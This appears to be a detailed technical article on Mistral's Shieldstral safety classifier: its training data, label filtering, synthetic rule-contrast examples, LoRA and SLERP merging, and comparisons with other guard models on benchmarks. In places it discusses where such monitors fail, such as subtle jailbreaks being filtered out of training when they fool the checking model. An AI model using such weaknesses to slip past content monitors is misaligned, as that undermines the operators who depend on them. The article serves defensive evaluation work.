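| Model | Size | Input | Output | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | Text, with or without images | Safe or unsafe, with category codes | Fourteen categories with editable descriptions |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B, 4B or 8B | Text | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | Nine categories, read strictly or loosely |
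| ShieldGemma | 2B, 9B or 27B | Text | Score | One principle per request; trained on six harm types |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20B or 120B | Text | Reasoning and a verdict | Operator's written policy |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4B | Text, with or without an image | Labels, with optional reasoning | Standard categories or operator's policy |
| DynaGuard | Up to 8B | Text | Verdict, with optional reasoning | Operator's list of rules |
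| AdaGuard | Varies; Gemma 4 E4B in the tests above | Text | Verdict for each rule, with reasoning on all, some or none | Operator's list of rules |
| Shieldstral | 3B (3.8B with vision encoder) | Text, image or both | Score | One question per request |

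## How was it trained to tell one rule from another?

DynaGuard often ignored its rule. To keep Shieldstral from doing the same, Calvi and colleagues trained it on the same texts paired with different questions, some with the answer "yes" and some with the answer "no". They built most of these examples from public datasets and had a language model write others. Mistral credits this data, more than the model's design, for how well such a small classifier performs.

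### What the 54.1 million examples contain

| Part | Examples | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Text from public datasets | 45.2 million | 84% |
| Text generated by a language model | 4.4 million | 8% |
| Images, with or without text | 4.5 million | 8% |

The public datasets cover general safety, toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaks, content moderation and the quality of chatbot responses. The image examples went through a separate process because a language model can write unsafe text but can't generate unsafe images.

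These figures count examples, so a message that comes with six questions counts six times, and extra copies count too. The gap in size between Shieldstral's training set and ShieldGemma's is therefore smaller than it looks, though probably still very large. Calvi and colleagues do not give the number of distinct texts.

### One format for many datasets

For each dataset, Mistral's team designed a "processor", a conversion procedure based on the dataset's own description. It determines what each label means, which questions it can be used to answer, and which instructions go with it. For example, a "toxic" label in one dataset might become a "yes" to "Is this content harmful?", and a "violence" label in another might become a "yes" to "Does this content promote violence?" If a third dataset records whether a chatbot refused a request, a refusal becomes a "yes" to "Does the assistant refuse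 to answer the user's request?"

A language model wrote several versions of each instruction, and the questions also come in several wordings. The training software picks from these at random, so the same text can appear with different instructions during training. This should help Shieldstral apply rules that operators phrase in their own words, since it can't learn to recognise a question about violence by one fixed sentence.

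The instruction also sets the strictness, which depends on the dataset:

| Instruction | Type of data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Jailbreaks, unsafe images | Catch subtle harms |
| Moderate | General safety, hate speech, toxicity | Balance missed violations against false alarms |
| Lenient | Response quality, dialogue | Flag only clear harm |

This is a fairly weak way to teach what "strict" means. Ideally, the model would see the same borderline text twice, with the answer "yes" under a strict instruction and "no" under a lenient one, but Calvi and colleagues describe no such pairs. If jailbreak data always comes with a strict instruction, the model can learn to be strict about anything that looks like a jailbreak and ignore the word "strict".

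The training data covers the questions better, because it pairs the same text with questions that have opposite answers. An operator who needs a particular distinction should therefore probably put it in the Query field, even if the Instruct field also explains it.

### Several questions about one text

The questions below are about a message that calls for violence against children. The first three are examples from *Shieldstral*, and the last two are invented using the same method.

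| Question | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this message unsafe?" | Yes | Any harm at all |
| "Does this content promote violence?" | Yes | The category |
| "Does this content promote violence toward children?" | Yes | The category and the target group |
| "Does this content promote illegal drugs?" | No | A category that is absent |
| "Does this content promote violence toward the elderly?" | No | A group that is absent |

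The last two rows stop a model from answering all five questions correctly just by recognising that the message is harmful, because that shortcut gets those two wrong. Mistral's team also paired harmless texts with general questions about harm, to which the answer is "no".

The "no" answers are reliable only if the original labels are complete. If annotators marked a message as violence but overlooked that it also harasses someone, a question about harassment gets a "no", and the model learns to miss harassment. This is a common risk with datasets in which people record only the most obvious problem. Calvi and colleagues do not discuss it, although their check on the labels, described below, should catch some of these errors.

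The method also produces far more "no" examples than "yes" examples, because a text usually violates only a few of the dozens of categories. To even out the numbers, Calvi and colleagues made k copies of each "yes" example, each with its own wording of the instruction and question. For a message with three "yes" examples and nine "no" examples, setting k to 3 gives nine of each. The copies add variety in wording but no new harmful content. The team does not report the values of k it used or the final ratio of "yes" to "no".

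### Removing doubtful labels

Publicly available safety datasets contain many mistakes, with harmless texts marked as harmful and vice versa. Mistral's team had an open-source language model classify the examples again and removed those where its label differed from the dataset's. The check covered both the general verdict (safe or unsafe) and the specific categories. Calvi and colleagues do not make clear whether an example was removed if the labels differed on either of these, or only if they differed on both.

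When the checking model disagrees with a label, either one may be wrong, and the model will be wrong most often on hard cases. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 examples are easy and 100 are hard, and that 5% of the labels in each group are wrong. The checking model judges 98% of the easy examples correctly but only 70% of the hard ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the annotators. The filter then removes about 48 of the 50 mislabelled examples, but it also removes about 46 correctly labelled ones. About 17 of these come from the 855 correctly labelled easy examples (2%), and about 29 come from the 95 correctly labelled hard ones (30%).

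The lost examples could include veiled threats, coded insults, or slurs that members of a group use among themselves. Losing subtle jailbreaks is a particular concern, because Mistral chose strict instructions for jailbreak data to teach Shieldstral to catch them. If a jailbreak fools the checking model, that model labels it safe, which contradicts the correct label, and the example is removed.

The filter can also pass on the checking model's biases. If that model tends to label a certain dialect as hostile, the filter keeps the examples in which annotators made the same mistake and removes many in which they did not. Shieldstral then learns from data in which a larger share of the examples in that dialect are labeled hostile than in the original data.

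Shieldstral has only two answers, with no equivalent of Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label for disputed items, and its training data is missing many of the items for which a score near 0.5 would make sense. This may make its scores more extreme than they should be.

The filter may still have been the right choice, since training on thousands of wrong labels would also do damage. But Calvi and colleagues do not report how many examples it removed, whether anyone reviewed a sample of them, or how the model performs when trained without it. Mistral acknowledges in the model card that some bias and noise remain in both the public and the generated data.

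### Generating texts that break one rule but not another

The public datasets mostly distinguish broad categories, such as violence and sexual content, and no developer can collect examples for every finer rule that operators might write. So Calvi and colleagues tried to teach the model the general skill of telling similar categories apart, hoping it would carry over to new ones.

Mistral began with a taxonomy of 11 broad classes and 73 narrow categories, drawn from 11 taxonomies in the public datasets. Some classes have many more categories than others. Criminal activity has 13, for example, while privacy has two. Each narrow category also has one of four severity levels, from low to critical, but the "yes" and "no" answers don't include the severity level.

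A generated example starts with a harmless text and takes four steps:

1. The software chooses a target category and a sibling category, meaning one next to it in the tree.
2. A language model rewrites the text so that it violates the target category but not the sibling. The prompt includes a description of each.
3. In the same reply, the language model writes one yes-or-no question about the target and another about the sibling. The prompt asks it to be creative and vary the phrasing.
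4. The software pairs the rewritten text with the target question and the answer "yes", then with the sibling question and the answer "no".

In an example from *Shieldstral*, the rewritten text praises a plan to wait until some people are asleep and then set the place on fire. The target question asks whether the text encourages or glorifies "acts of physical violence", and the answer is "yes". The answer to the question about the sibling category is "no", even though the text is plainly dangerous.

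Mistral's team generated chatbot responses by giving the language model the user's original prompt as context and having it rewrite only the response. In a simpler version of the process, the team didn't specify a category, so the language model chose any kind of violation that fit the text naturally and wrote a general question about safety.

Pairs like the arson example penalise a model that ignores the question. Such a model must give both questions the same probability of "yes", p. Under cross-entropy loss, its total penalty for the pair is −ln(p) − ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is about 1.39, so the model can't do better than a coin flip. A model that uses the question and gives each correct answer a probability of 0.95 has a total penalty of about 0.10.

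The "no" answers should also be more reliable than those in public datasets, where "no" often means only that nobody recorded a violation. Here, the language model wrote the text specifically to avoid the sibling category. But language models don't always follow such instructions, and siblings can be hard to keep apart. For example, Mistral's tree has both Insult and Toxicity under hate and harassment, and it would be difficult to write a convincing insult that isn't also toxic. Calvi and colleagues describe using a separate language model to check every label in the generated *test* examples. They describe no such check for the generated training examples, although the model card mentions "multi-model verification" of the data in general.

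A bigger gap is that the generated pairs, as Calvi and colleagues describe them, don't target the difference between a harmful text and an acceptable one on the same subject. Operators often need to make that distinction, as in the earlier ransomware example. In each pair, though, both questions are about kinds of harm, and the text always contains one of them. The public datasets may include some examples of the distinction.

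### Passing "yes" up the tree

A text that violates a narrow category also violates every broader category above it. Calvi and colleagues used this to get more training examples from each rewrite. The arson text gets a "yes" for its narrow category, the subcategory above it, and the broad class "Violence & Physical Harm". The software takes the extra questions from templates, without using the language model again. Training on both narrow and broad questions also prepares Shieldstral for operators who write rules at different levels of detail.

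A "no" for a sibling category can't be applied to the parent category in the same way. The sibling and the target share a parent, so a text that violates the target but not the sibling still violates the parent.

A rewrite for a narrow category therefore produces three "yes" examples and one "no" example. If every rewrite produced four examples, the 4.4 million generated examples would come from about 1.1 million rewritten texts. The number could be higher, because Mistral's team also generated texts directly for the broader categories, which have fewer levels above them, so each text produces fewer examples.

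The extra examples make it easier for a model to score well while ignoring the question. Such a model gets half the answers right when a text has one "yes" and one "no", but with three "yes" answers and one "no", it can get 75% right by always answering "yes" to these texts. This may be one reason the version of Shieldstral trained with generated data flagged too much. On a validation set of unfamiliar rules, it caught 95.0% of violations, but about a quarter of the items it flagged were not violations.

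### Training a small set of numbers with LoRA

The layers of a language model consist largely of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, can change every number in them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it:

W_new = W + B × A

Suppose W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, or 9 million numbers. If B is a tall, narrow matrix with 3,000 rows and 16 columns, and A is a short, wide one with 16 rows and 3,000 columns, together they contain 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many as W. Their product is the same size as W, so a developer can add it to W after training, and the finished model runs as fast as before. The width of B, 16 in this example, is called the rank. A low rank saves memory during training but limits the changes the correction can make to W.

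Calvi and colleagues applied LoRA to the language model and apparently left the vision encoder unchanged. They trained the model to predict only the final "yes" or "no", not the words of the content itself.

Mistral also tried full fine-tuning, which performed about as well as LoRA. On validation data from Aegis v2, a public safety dataset, full fine-tuning had an F1 of 87.8% and LoRA 87.1%. On the generated validation set, LoRA scored higher, at 84.4% to 83.9%. Mistral chose LoRA because it needed fewer computing resources. It does not report the rank, the learning rate or the number of passes through the data.

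### Blending three models with SLERP

Mistral trained two versions of Shieldstral, called checkpoints, one on only the public datasets and the other on the generated text as well. The second was much better at fine distinctions but slightly worse on Aegis v2. Calvi and colleagues suggest that the generated text may have shifted the model away from the kind of content found in ordinary benchmarks.

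They then blended the two checkpoints with a third model, Ministral-3B-Instruct, which Mistral had already trained to follow instructions. The weights of the blend are:

- 0.6 for the checkpoint trained on public and generated data, which supplies the ability to tell similar rules apart
- 0.3 for the checkpoint trained only on public data, which keeps the model close to standard benchmarks
- 0.1 for the instruct model, which adds general skill at following instructions

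The result is a single model of the same size as each of the three, so it costs no more to run.

The simplest way to blend two models is to average each number in one with the corresponding number in the other. Mistral used spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which Ken Shoemake introduced in 1985 for animating rotations in computer graphics. SLERP treats a list of weights as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and moves from one arrow to another along an arc instead of a straight line:

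slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × a + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × b

Here a and b are the two lists of weights, Ω is the angle between them, and t sets how far to move from a (t = 0) to b (t = 1). The angle comes from cos Ω = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of a and b as arrows. Developers often apply the formula separately to each matrix or layer, as in *SimMerge* (2026), a paper on choosing merging methods.

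The arc matters because averaging two arrows along a straight line gives a shorter arrow. If two arrows of length 1 are at right angles, their average has a length of about 0.71, while the halfway point on the arc still has a length of 1. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), lists preserving length as SLERP's main advantage, since a model whose weights have shrunk may work less well.

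For Shieldstral, SLERP's advantage over a plain average is probably small. All three models appear to descend from the same base model, and fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so the angles between the models should be narrow. At an angle of 5 degrees, a halfway plain average is only 0.1% shorter than the original arrows. At the same angle, with t set to one third, SLERP multiplies the two lists by 0.6671 and 0.3337, where a plain average would use 0.6667 and 0.3333.

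SLERP also blends only two models at a time, so Mistral's team merged the three in steps. They do not give the order or the fraction, t, for each step. *Querit-Reranker* (2026), a paper on a search model, gives a rule that would work: at each step, t is the new model's weight divided by the total weight so far, including the new model's. The public-only checkpoint would join the public-plus-generated one with t = 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3, and the instruct model would then join with t = 0.1.

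The order of merging can affect the result, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*. Partly for this reason, *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) leaves SLERP out of its three-model comparisons. If the three lists of weights were equally long and all at right angles to each other, the public-only checkpoint would be multiplied by 0.49 when merged second and by 0.45 when merged last. The difference is close to zero when the angles are small.

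When the angles are narrow, the whole recipe comes close to a weighted average, which is easier to interpret. If W is the base model and each D is the change that training made to it, then

merged model ≈ W + 0.6 × D_public+generated + 0.3 × D_public + 0.1 × D_instruct

The public datasets shaped two of these changes, which together make up 0.9 of the blend, while the generated text shaped only one, with a weight of 0.6. Blending therefore reduces the influence of the generated text without removing it. Mistral's team could adjust the balance in minutes, whereas changing the mix of training data would have required retraining the model.

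On the validation data, the blend recovered 0.9 of the 1.4 points of F1 lost on Aegis v2 when generated text was added, and it beat both checkpoints on unfamiliar rules. On those rules, it wrongly flagged much less content than the public-plus-generated checkpoint, with a precision of 92.0% compared with 75.9%, but its recall was lower, at 85.7% compared with 95.0%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit in models that turn text into vectors for search. They trained several models on different samples of the same data and merged them. The merged model did better than one trained on all the data at once, including on types of task absent from training. This makes it more plausible that blending helped Shieldstral with new rules.

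It is less clear that SLERP itself helped, because Calvi and colleagues do not compare it with a plain average. In *Querit-Reranker*, SLERP scored 61.44 and a plain weighted average 60.94, but the two merges also gave the component models different weights, so the difference may not be due to SLERP. Calvi and colleagues also don't report results for a blend of the two Shieldstral checkpoints without the instruct model. Adding the instruct model to each checkpoint separately raised F1 on unfamiliar rules by 4.2 points for the public-only checkpoint but only 0.2 for the other, so the instruct model could have contributed very little to the final model.

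### Unnamed datasets and models

Calvi and colleagues name the benchmarks they tested Shieldstral on, but not the public datasets they trained it on. They also don't break down the 45.2 million examples by source, topic or language. An operator who moderates Korean posts, for instance, can't find out how much Korean text the model was trained on.

The missing dataset names also make the test results harder to interpret. Calvi and colleagues state that they kept all test examples out of the training data. But some of the benchmarks, including BeaverTails and Aegis v2, come from datasets that also have a training portion. If Mistral used those portions, Shieldstral could have learned each dataset's labelling conventions, which would raise its benchmark scores without making it perform equally well on an operator's own content.

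The paper also doesn't name the language models that paraphrased the instructions, checked the labels and rewrote the harmless texts. Calvi and colleagues used different language models to generate the final test set for unfamiliar rules, so that Shieldstral couldn't score well just by recognising one model's style. This gives less protection if the models write alike, as two versions from the same developer may.

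Other developers can still copy much of the method, because *Shieldstral* includes the full prompts for generating text. They would have to supply their own harmless texts and choose their own language model, and many commercial models would refuse to write the harmful versions.

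## Does it apply rules it has never seen?

Mistral says in its announcement that Shieldstral's skill at separating similar kinds of harm "transfers to unseen, user-defined policies". The main evidence is its F1 of 91.3% on a test that Calvi and colleagues built for this purpose. This is a good score, but every rule in the test is a short question about one type of harm, much simpler than most platforms' policies.

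### One question, two harmful texts

The test has its own category tree, with 12 broad categories, 26 middle ones and 52 narrow ones. Physical Harm, for example, includes Direct Violence, which is divided into Physical Violence and Kidnapping. Mistral's team wrote one question by hand for each of the 90 categories and kept it fixed for the whole test. Each test pair uses the same question with two different texts, unlike the training pairs, which use two questions with the same text.

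A language model made the pair for Physical Violence by twice rewriting a harmless text, "Can people really control gravitational forces with their minds?" One version describes physical harm and the other describes a kidnapping. Shieldstral receives each version with the question "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?" The correct answer is "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. A model that only detects danger answers "yes" both times and gets the second wrong.

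Memorising which texts are violations doesn't help either, because the right answer depends on both the text and the question. Kidnapping has its own question and pairs, in which a text about a kidnapping gets a "yes".

A separate language model then checked each item, and Mistral's team discarded those that failed. Like the filter on the training data, this check probably removed some borderline cases.

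### How new the rules are

To keep the test separate from the training data, Calvi and colleagues used different categories, different language models to write and check the items, and different harmless texts to start from. No narrow category in the test matches any single narrow category in training. For example, the training categories divide sexual content mainly by how explicit it is, while the test categories divide it by consent. Privacy has two narrow categories in training and four in the test, including doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and trade secrets.

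The broad categories are much less new. Calvi and colleagues say that 10 of the 12 have loose counterparts in training, but their own comparison of the two trees suggests that all 12 do. Property Crime, Cybercrime and Drug Crimes are all parts of one training class, Criminal Activity, and the other nine each have their own counterpart.

The test therefore has new names and boundaries but no new subjects. It includes nothing like a gaming forum's rule against posts about cheating, which would be new in a stronger sense.

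### Strong and weak categories

GPT-OSS-Safeguard came first with an F1 of 94.1%, followed by Nemotron 3.5 with 91.8% and Shieldstral with 91.3%, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*. GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Nemotron 3.5 both reasoned at high effort before answering. GPT-OSS-Safeguard also received a policy prompt for each category, which may have given it more information than Shieldstral got from its question.

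The half-point gap between Nemotron 3.5 and Shieldstral could easily be chance. Calvi and colleagues do not give the number of test items. Random variation would typically move a score near 91% by about 0.9 points with 1,000 items and about 0.3 points with 10,000.

The results by category differ much more. The table gives F1 for a selection.

| Category | Shieldstral | GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | Nemotron 3.5 | ShieldGemma 9B |
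|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism (narrow) | 95.3% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 86.4% |
| Erotic Content (narrow) | 94.2% | 96.4% | 65.3% | 39.2% |
| Group Attacks (middle) | 93.9% | 65.0% | 94.2% | 67.3% |
| Defamation (narrow) | 91.9% | 67.6% | 92.8% | 67.2% |
| Physical Violence (narrow) | 87.8% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Kidnapping (narrow) | 83.0% | 94.3% | 88.8% | 95.5% |
| State Security (middle) | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.9% | 69.0% |
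| Mass Violence (middle) | 72.6% | 81.9% | 82.3% | 37.4% |

Shieldstral did best on concrete harms such as animal cruelty (98.6%) and piracy (98.2%). Its weakest areas were two middle categories, Mass Violence and State Security, but it did well on the narrow categories inside them. The two in Mass Violence are Genocide (90.8%) and Violent Threats (91.9%), and it scored at least 92% on both of those in State Security.

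Mass Violence may be a badly drawn category. The tree puts Violent Threats under it, although a threat against one person is not mass violence in the ordinary sense, and the two reasoning models also scored far below their averages on it. State Security looks more like a weakness specific to Shieldstral, since both reasoning models scored about 91% on it. In either case, an operator would probably do better to ask about espionage and terrorism separately than in one question about state security.

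Google's ShieldGemma learned from a tiny fraction as many examples as Shieldstral, but it beat Shieldstral in all six narrow categories of Physical Harm, and on hacking by 98.6% to 93.7%. This counts against the idea that Shieldstral's huge training set explains its adaptability, although ShieldGemma is also more than twice Shieldstral's size, which may have helped. ShieldGemma's failures were much worse, though. It scored 52.8% on child grooming, where Shieldstral scored 88.5%. Shieldstral's advantage is mainly its consistency.

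### What a model that always says "yes" would score

Calvi and colleagues used a validation set of unfamiliar rules during development. On this set, training on public data brought F1 to 61.1%, generated data raised it to 84.4%, and the final blend reached 88.7%. The paper gives no baseline, so these figures are hard to interpret.

The simplest baseline is a model that answers "yes" to everything. Its recall is 100%, and its precision equals the share of items for which "yes" is correct, here called φ. The general formula for F1 in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) then reduces to

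F1 = 2φ / (1 + φ)

The paper does not state φ either, but its other figures imply it. The base model never answered "yes" and was right 37.8% of the time, so "yes" must be correct for the other 62.2%. The trained versions provide a check. If a version has precision P and recall R, then its missed violations are a share φ(1 − R) of all items, and its false alarms are a share φR(1/P − 1). Together they make up all its errors:

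1 − accuracy = φ × [(1 − R) + R(1/P − 1)]

For the version trained on public data, this gives 0.373 = φ × (0.540 + 0.047), so φ is about 63.6%. The next version gives 63.7% and the final one 63.9%. The small mismatch with 62.2% has no obvious explanation, but it hardly matters here because always answering "yes" would score between 76.7% and 78.0% across this range of φ.

The second row and the last column of this table are calculated from the paper's figures.

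| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Non-matching items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "yes" | 62–64% | 62–64% | 100% | 77–78% | 100% |
| Public data | 62.7% | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 8% |
| Public and generated data | 77.6% | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | 53% |
| Final merge | 86.1% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 13% |

The last column is useful because it does not change with the ratio of matching to non-matching items. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains that precision does change with this ratio.

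Calvi and colleagues take the F1 score of 61.1% as evidence that public data alone lets the model generalise to unseen policies. But that score is about 16 points below what always answering "yes" would get, and the model's accuracy is no better than that baseline's. The model had still learned something, since it flagged 46% of the matching texts and only 8% of the others. It flagged too few texts at a threshold of 0.5, which lowers F1 sharply when most of the right answers are "yes".

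The 84.4% is only 6 to 8 points above the baseline. This version flagged more than half of the non-matching texts, which the generated pairs were supposed to prevent.

Much of the 23.3-point gain from generated data may therefore have come from answering "yes" more often. A rough calculation supports this, assuming that the margins between "yes" and "no" follow two bell curves of equal width, one for matching texts and one for the rest. With a threshold low enough to catch 95% of violations, the version trained only on public data would have had an F1 of about 82%. Mistral has not published the real margins, which may be distributed differently.

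Merging the models seems to have helped more. It raised precision sharply but lowered recall. The final model would miss 143 of 1,000 violating texts instead of 50, but it would wrongly flag about 130 of 1,000 non-matching texts instead of 530. Raising the threshold alone probably wouldn't have reduced false flags as much. On the same bell-curve assumption, a threshold high enough to lower recall to 85.7% would still have flagged about 31% of non-matching texts.

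The merge still depended on the generated data. Without it, a merge of the public-data version and the instruct model reached only 65.3%.

A model can have a higher F1 score than another and still be worse at following the policy it is given. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same image under different policies, some of which allowed it and some of which did not. On one half of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, had an F1 of 65.9% and an accuracy of 50.0%, which is what a model that nearly always answers "unsafe" would get. GPT-5.4 had a lower F1, 57.8%. But on a score that gives credit only for handling a change of policy correctly, GPT-5.4 got 42.7 and the small model got 2.0.

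Mistral does not report how often the final model gets both texts in a validation pair right. If its mistakes on the two texts were independent, it would do so about 74% of the time.

Shieldstral's 91.3% on the final test is well above what it would score by always answering "yes": 66.7% if half the test items match their questions, or 77% to 78% if the mix is the same as in the validation set. It also did better on the final test than on the validation set, even though the validation items came from the same language models as the training data. Familiarity with one model's writing style therefore probably doesn't explain its success.

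### An easier task than moderation

Both texts in every test pair are harmful, and the prompt for generating the "no" text forbids any terms related to the target category. The kidnapping text should therefore contain no words associated with physical violence, so a model could often answer correctly by checking whether the text and the question are about the same topic.

Moderators often have to distinguish between texts on the same topic. A threat to beat someone up and a news report about a beating use many of the same words, but a platform may ban the threat and allow the report. Both would get a "yes" on the test question about whether a text "describes" physical harm.

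In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts by running a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order, on seven public benchmarks for compliance with written rules. Even without seeing the rules, the model did so well on four of the benchmarks that they couldn't show whether a more advanced model was using the rules. A model that sees only the text should do poorly on Mistral's pairs. But a simple model that compares the words in the text with those in the question might do well, and Calvi and colleagues don't report testing one.

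The test items also come from nearly the same rewriting procedure as the generated training data, and gains on material that resembles the training data don't always carry over to other material. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from one benchmark's training portion to its model's training data raised the model's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely improved its scores on two others. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that QwenGuard, an image model, scored 84.6 on its developers' own benchmark but 43.6 on other safety benchmarks.

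Results from a second test of unfamiliar rules suggest that Mistral's test is fairly easy. Kazemi Rad and colleagues set aside 20 categories before generating any training data for AdaGuard, then had people check the quality of the generated verdicts. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, at high reasoning effort, scored 77.7% on those categories and 94.1% on Mistral's test. The tests also differ in format, since a request in AdaGuard's test can contain several policies.

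### Definitions, exceptions and borderline cases

A platform's written policy is usually much more detailed than "no violence". In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a standard format for the policies they used to train a small moderation model. Each policy defines the harm, lists violations and exceptions, and gives examples of borderline cases. In Mistral's example of a test item, the Instruct field tells Shieldstral to evaluate whether the document matches the query, but contains no definition or exceptions.

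An exception in the rules can change the correct classification of a post even when its content stays the same. In the benchmark for *Case as Judge* (2026), content safety experts wrote exemptions for several kinds of posts, including educational material about the law or preventing harm. A post that qualifies moves to a lower risk level, even if it contains alarming words.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how guard models handle this kind of complexity. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first policy has about 16 rules that the model can judge separately. The second adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. The third also has exceptions and conditions, but it uses invented concepts defined in the policy, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about harm.

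The benchmark measures error as the number of rules the model gets wrong divided by the number that either the model or the answer key lists as violated. The F1 scores below are calculated from this error rate, d, as 2(1 − d) / (2 − d), so that they can be compared with the results on Mistral's test. FlexGuard is another guard model that accepts an operator's policy.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
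|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, whole policy at once | 90% | 64% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, one rule at a time | 91% | 90% | 79% |
| FlexGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 88% | 80% | 70% |
| DynaGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 69% | 55% | 53% |
| Always "yes" | 51% | 36% | 34% |

The leader on Mistral's test does almost as well on separate rules, but its score falls sharply when it has to work out how the rules in a long policy affect each other. Most of the drop disappears when it judges one rule at a time, because the benchmark then supplies each rule with the relevant parts of the policy.

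This is fairly encouraging for Shieldstral, which also takes one question at a time. An operator could put a rule in the Query field and its exceptions in the Instruct field. But Zhang and colleagues did not test Shieldstral. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is larger and reasons before it answers, and the performance of the two 8-billion-parameter models dropped more when exceptions were added.

Answering in a single token may make complicated rules harder to apply. Sadhu and colleagues built sets of two rules and two scenarios in which each rule allows one scenario and forbids the other. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90 days. In one scenario the company kept the data for 30 days, and in the other for 400. A model has to combine the rule with the scenario to get all four answers right, and guessing succeeds in 6.25% of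 sets. A general-purpose model that had to answer in one token got none of the sets completely right. The same model got 74.4% right on a small sample when it could reason first.

LPG, a guard that Li and colleagues trained specifically to follow supplied policies, still got only 1.0% of the sets right. In a separate check, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct. LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, although it usually cited the correct rule.

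Shieldstral was not in that study either, and its result might be better. The cases depend on comparing numbers, which is unusual in content moderation, and Shieldstral's training specifically penalises ignoring the question.

Chakrabarti and colleagues provide the best reason to think that a model can apply new rules when it outputs only a single token. Their model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters and answers with one digit. They trained it on full policies that contradict each other, so the same text could violate one policy and be acceptable under another. Some policies differed only in a detail, such as whether hate speech rules protected a particular group. On texts and policy variations held out of training, CoPE had an F1 of 91% for hate speech and 88% for self-harm, but only 73% for harassment. These are the developers' own results, and they cover only English.

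Calvi and colleagues don't describe training Shieldstral on pairs of full policies like these. Their training questions vary in subject and breadth, but a rule such as "flag advice on opioids unless it tells the patient to see a doctor" includes an exception, and Shieldstral may never have been trained to apply one.

The test also doesn't show how much the wording of a rule matters, because each category has a fixed question. The paper gives two versions of the Physical Violence question, one about "deliberate physical harm" and the other about "physical violence or assault". The second fits a text about poisoning less well. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four language models sometimes changed their verdicts when a policy was reworded, even though human or model annotators had certified the new wording as equivalent. The varied wording in Shieldstral's training data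 should make its verdicts more stable, but Mistral does not report how often they change when a rule is reworded.

Outside researchers have since given Shieldstral longer policies, such as the Bluesky policy that Majumdar and colleagues used and a 14-category policy from Ovalle and colleagues. Before relying on the model, an operator can run a small version of CoPE's test by collecting texts near the boundary of a rule, changing one exception, and checking that the verdicts change only for the texts that exception affects.

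## Does it match text guard models seven times its size?

On existing text benchmarks, Shieldstral ties with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-Safeguard, the largest model in Mistral's comparison, at an average F1 of 84.9%. The Decoder reports averages of 84.0% for Qwen3Guard 8B, 83.3% for Nemotron 3.5, 69.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 54.7% for ShieldGemma 9B. Shieldstral does better than GPT-OSS-Safeguard in English but worse in most other languages. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is seven times Shieldstral's size by only one way of measuring size.

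### Results by benchmark

The average covers 18 splits, each either the prompts or the responses from one benchmark. Mistral's model card gives scores for 15 of them, and the table below shows ten. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes most of the English benchmarks, because it tests its own guard model on them.

| Split | What it contains | Shieldstral | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Qwen3Guard | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 |
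|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Real messages to an online chatbot | 84.1% | 79.8% | 75.6% | 72.2% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Texts in eight risk categories | 81.4% | 84.0% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| WildGuardTest prompts | Direct requests and jailbreaks | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 74.3% |
| HarmBench prompts | Requests for harmful or copyrighted material | 99.4% | 94.5% | 99.3% | 96.1% | 97.9% |
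| WildGuardTest responses | Chatbots' answers to the prompts above | 80.4% | 80.7% | 79.6% | 77.6% | 66.8% |
| Aegis v2 responses | Chatbot answers from a general safety dataset | 87.2% | 75.2% | 86.2% | 84.9% | 64.7% |
| BeaverTails | An early chatbot's answers, in 14 harm categories | 85.0% | 83.8% | 85.9% | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| XSTest | Answers to prompts that may only sound dangerous | 93.5% | 93.8% | 92.9% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
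| PolyGuard prompts | Requests in 17 languages | 84.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 80.5% | 62.1% |
| RTP-LX prompts | Toxic language in 28 languages | 70.3% | 83.9% | 67.3% | 86.1% | 43.9% |

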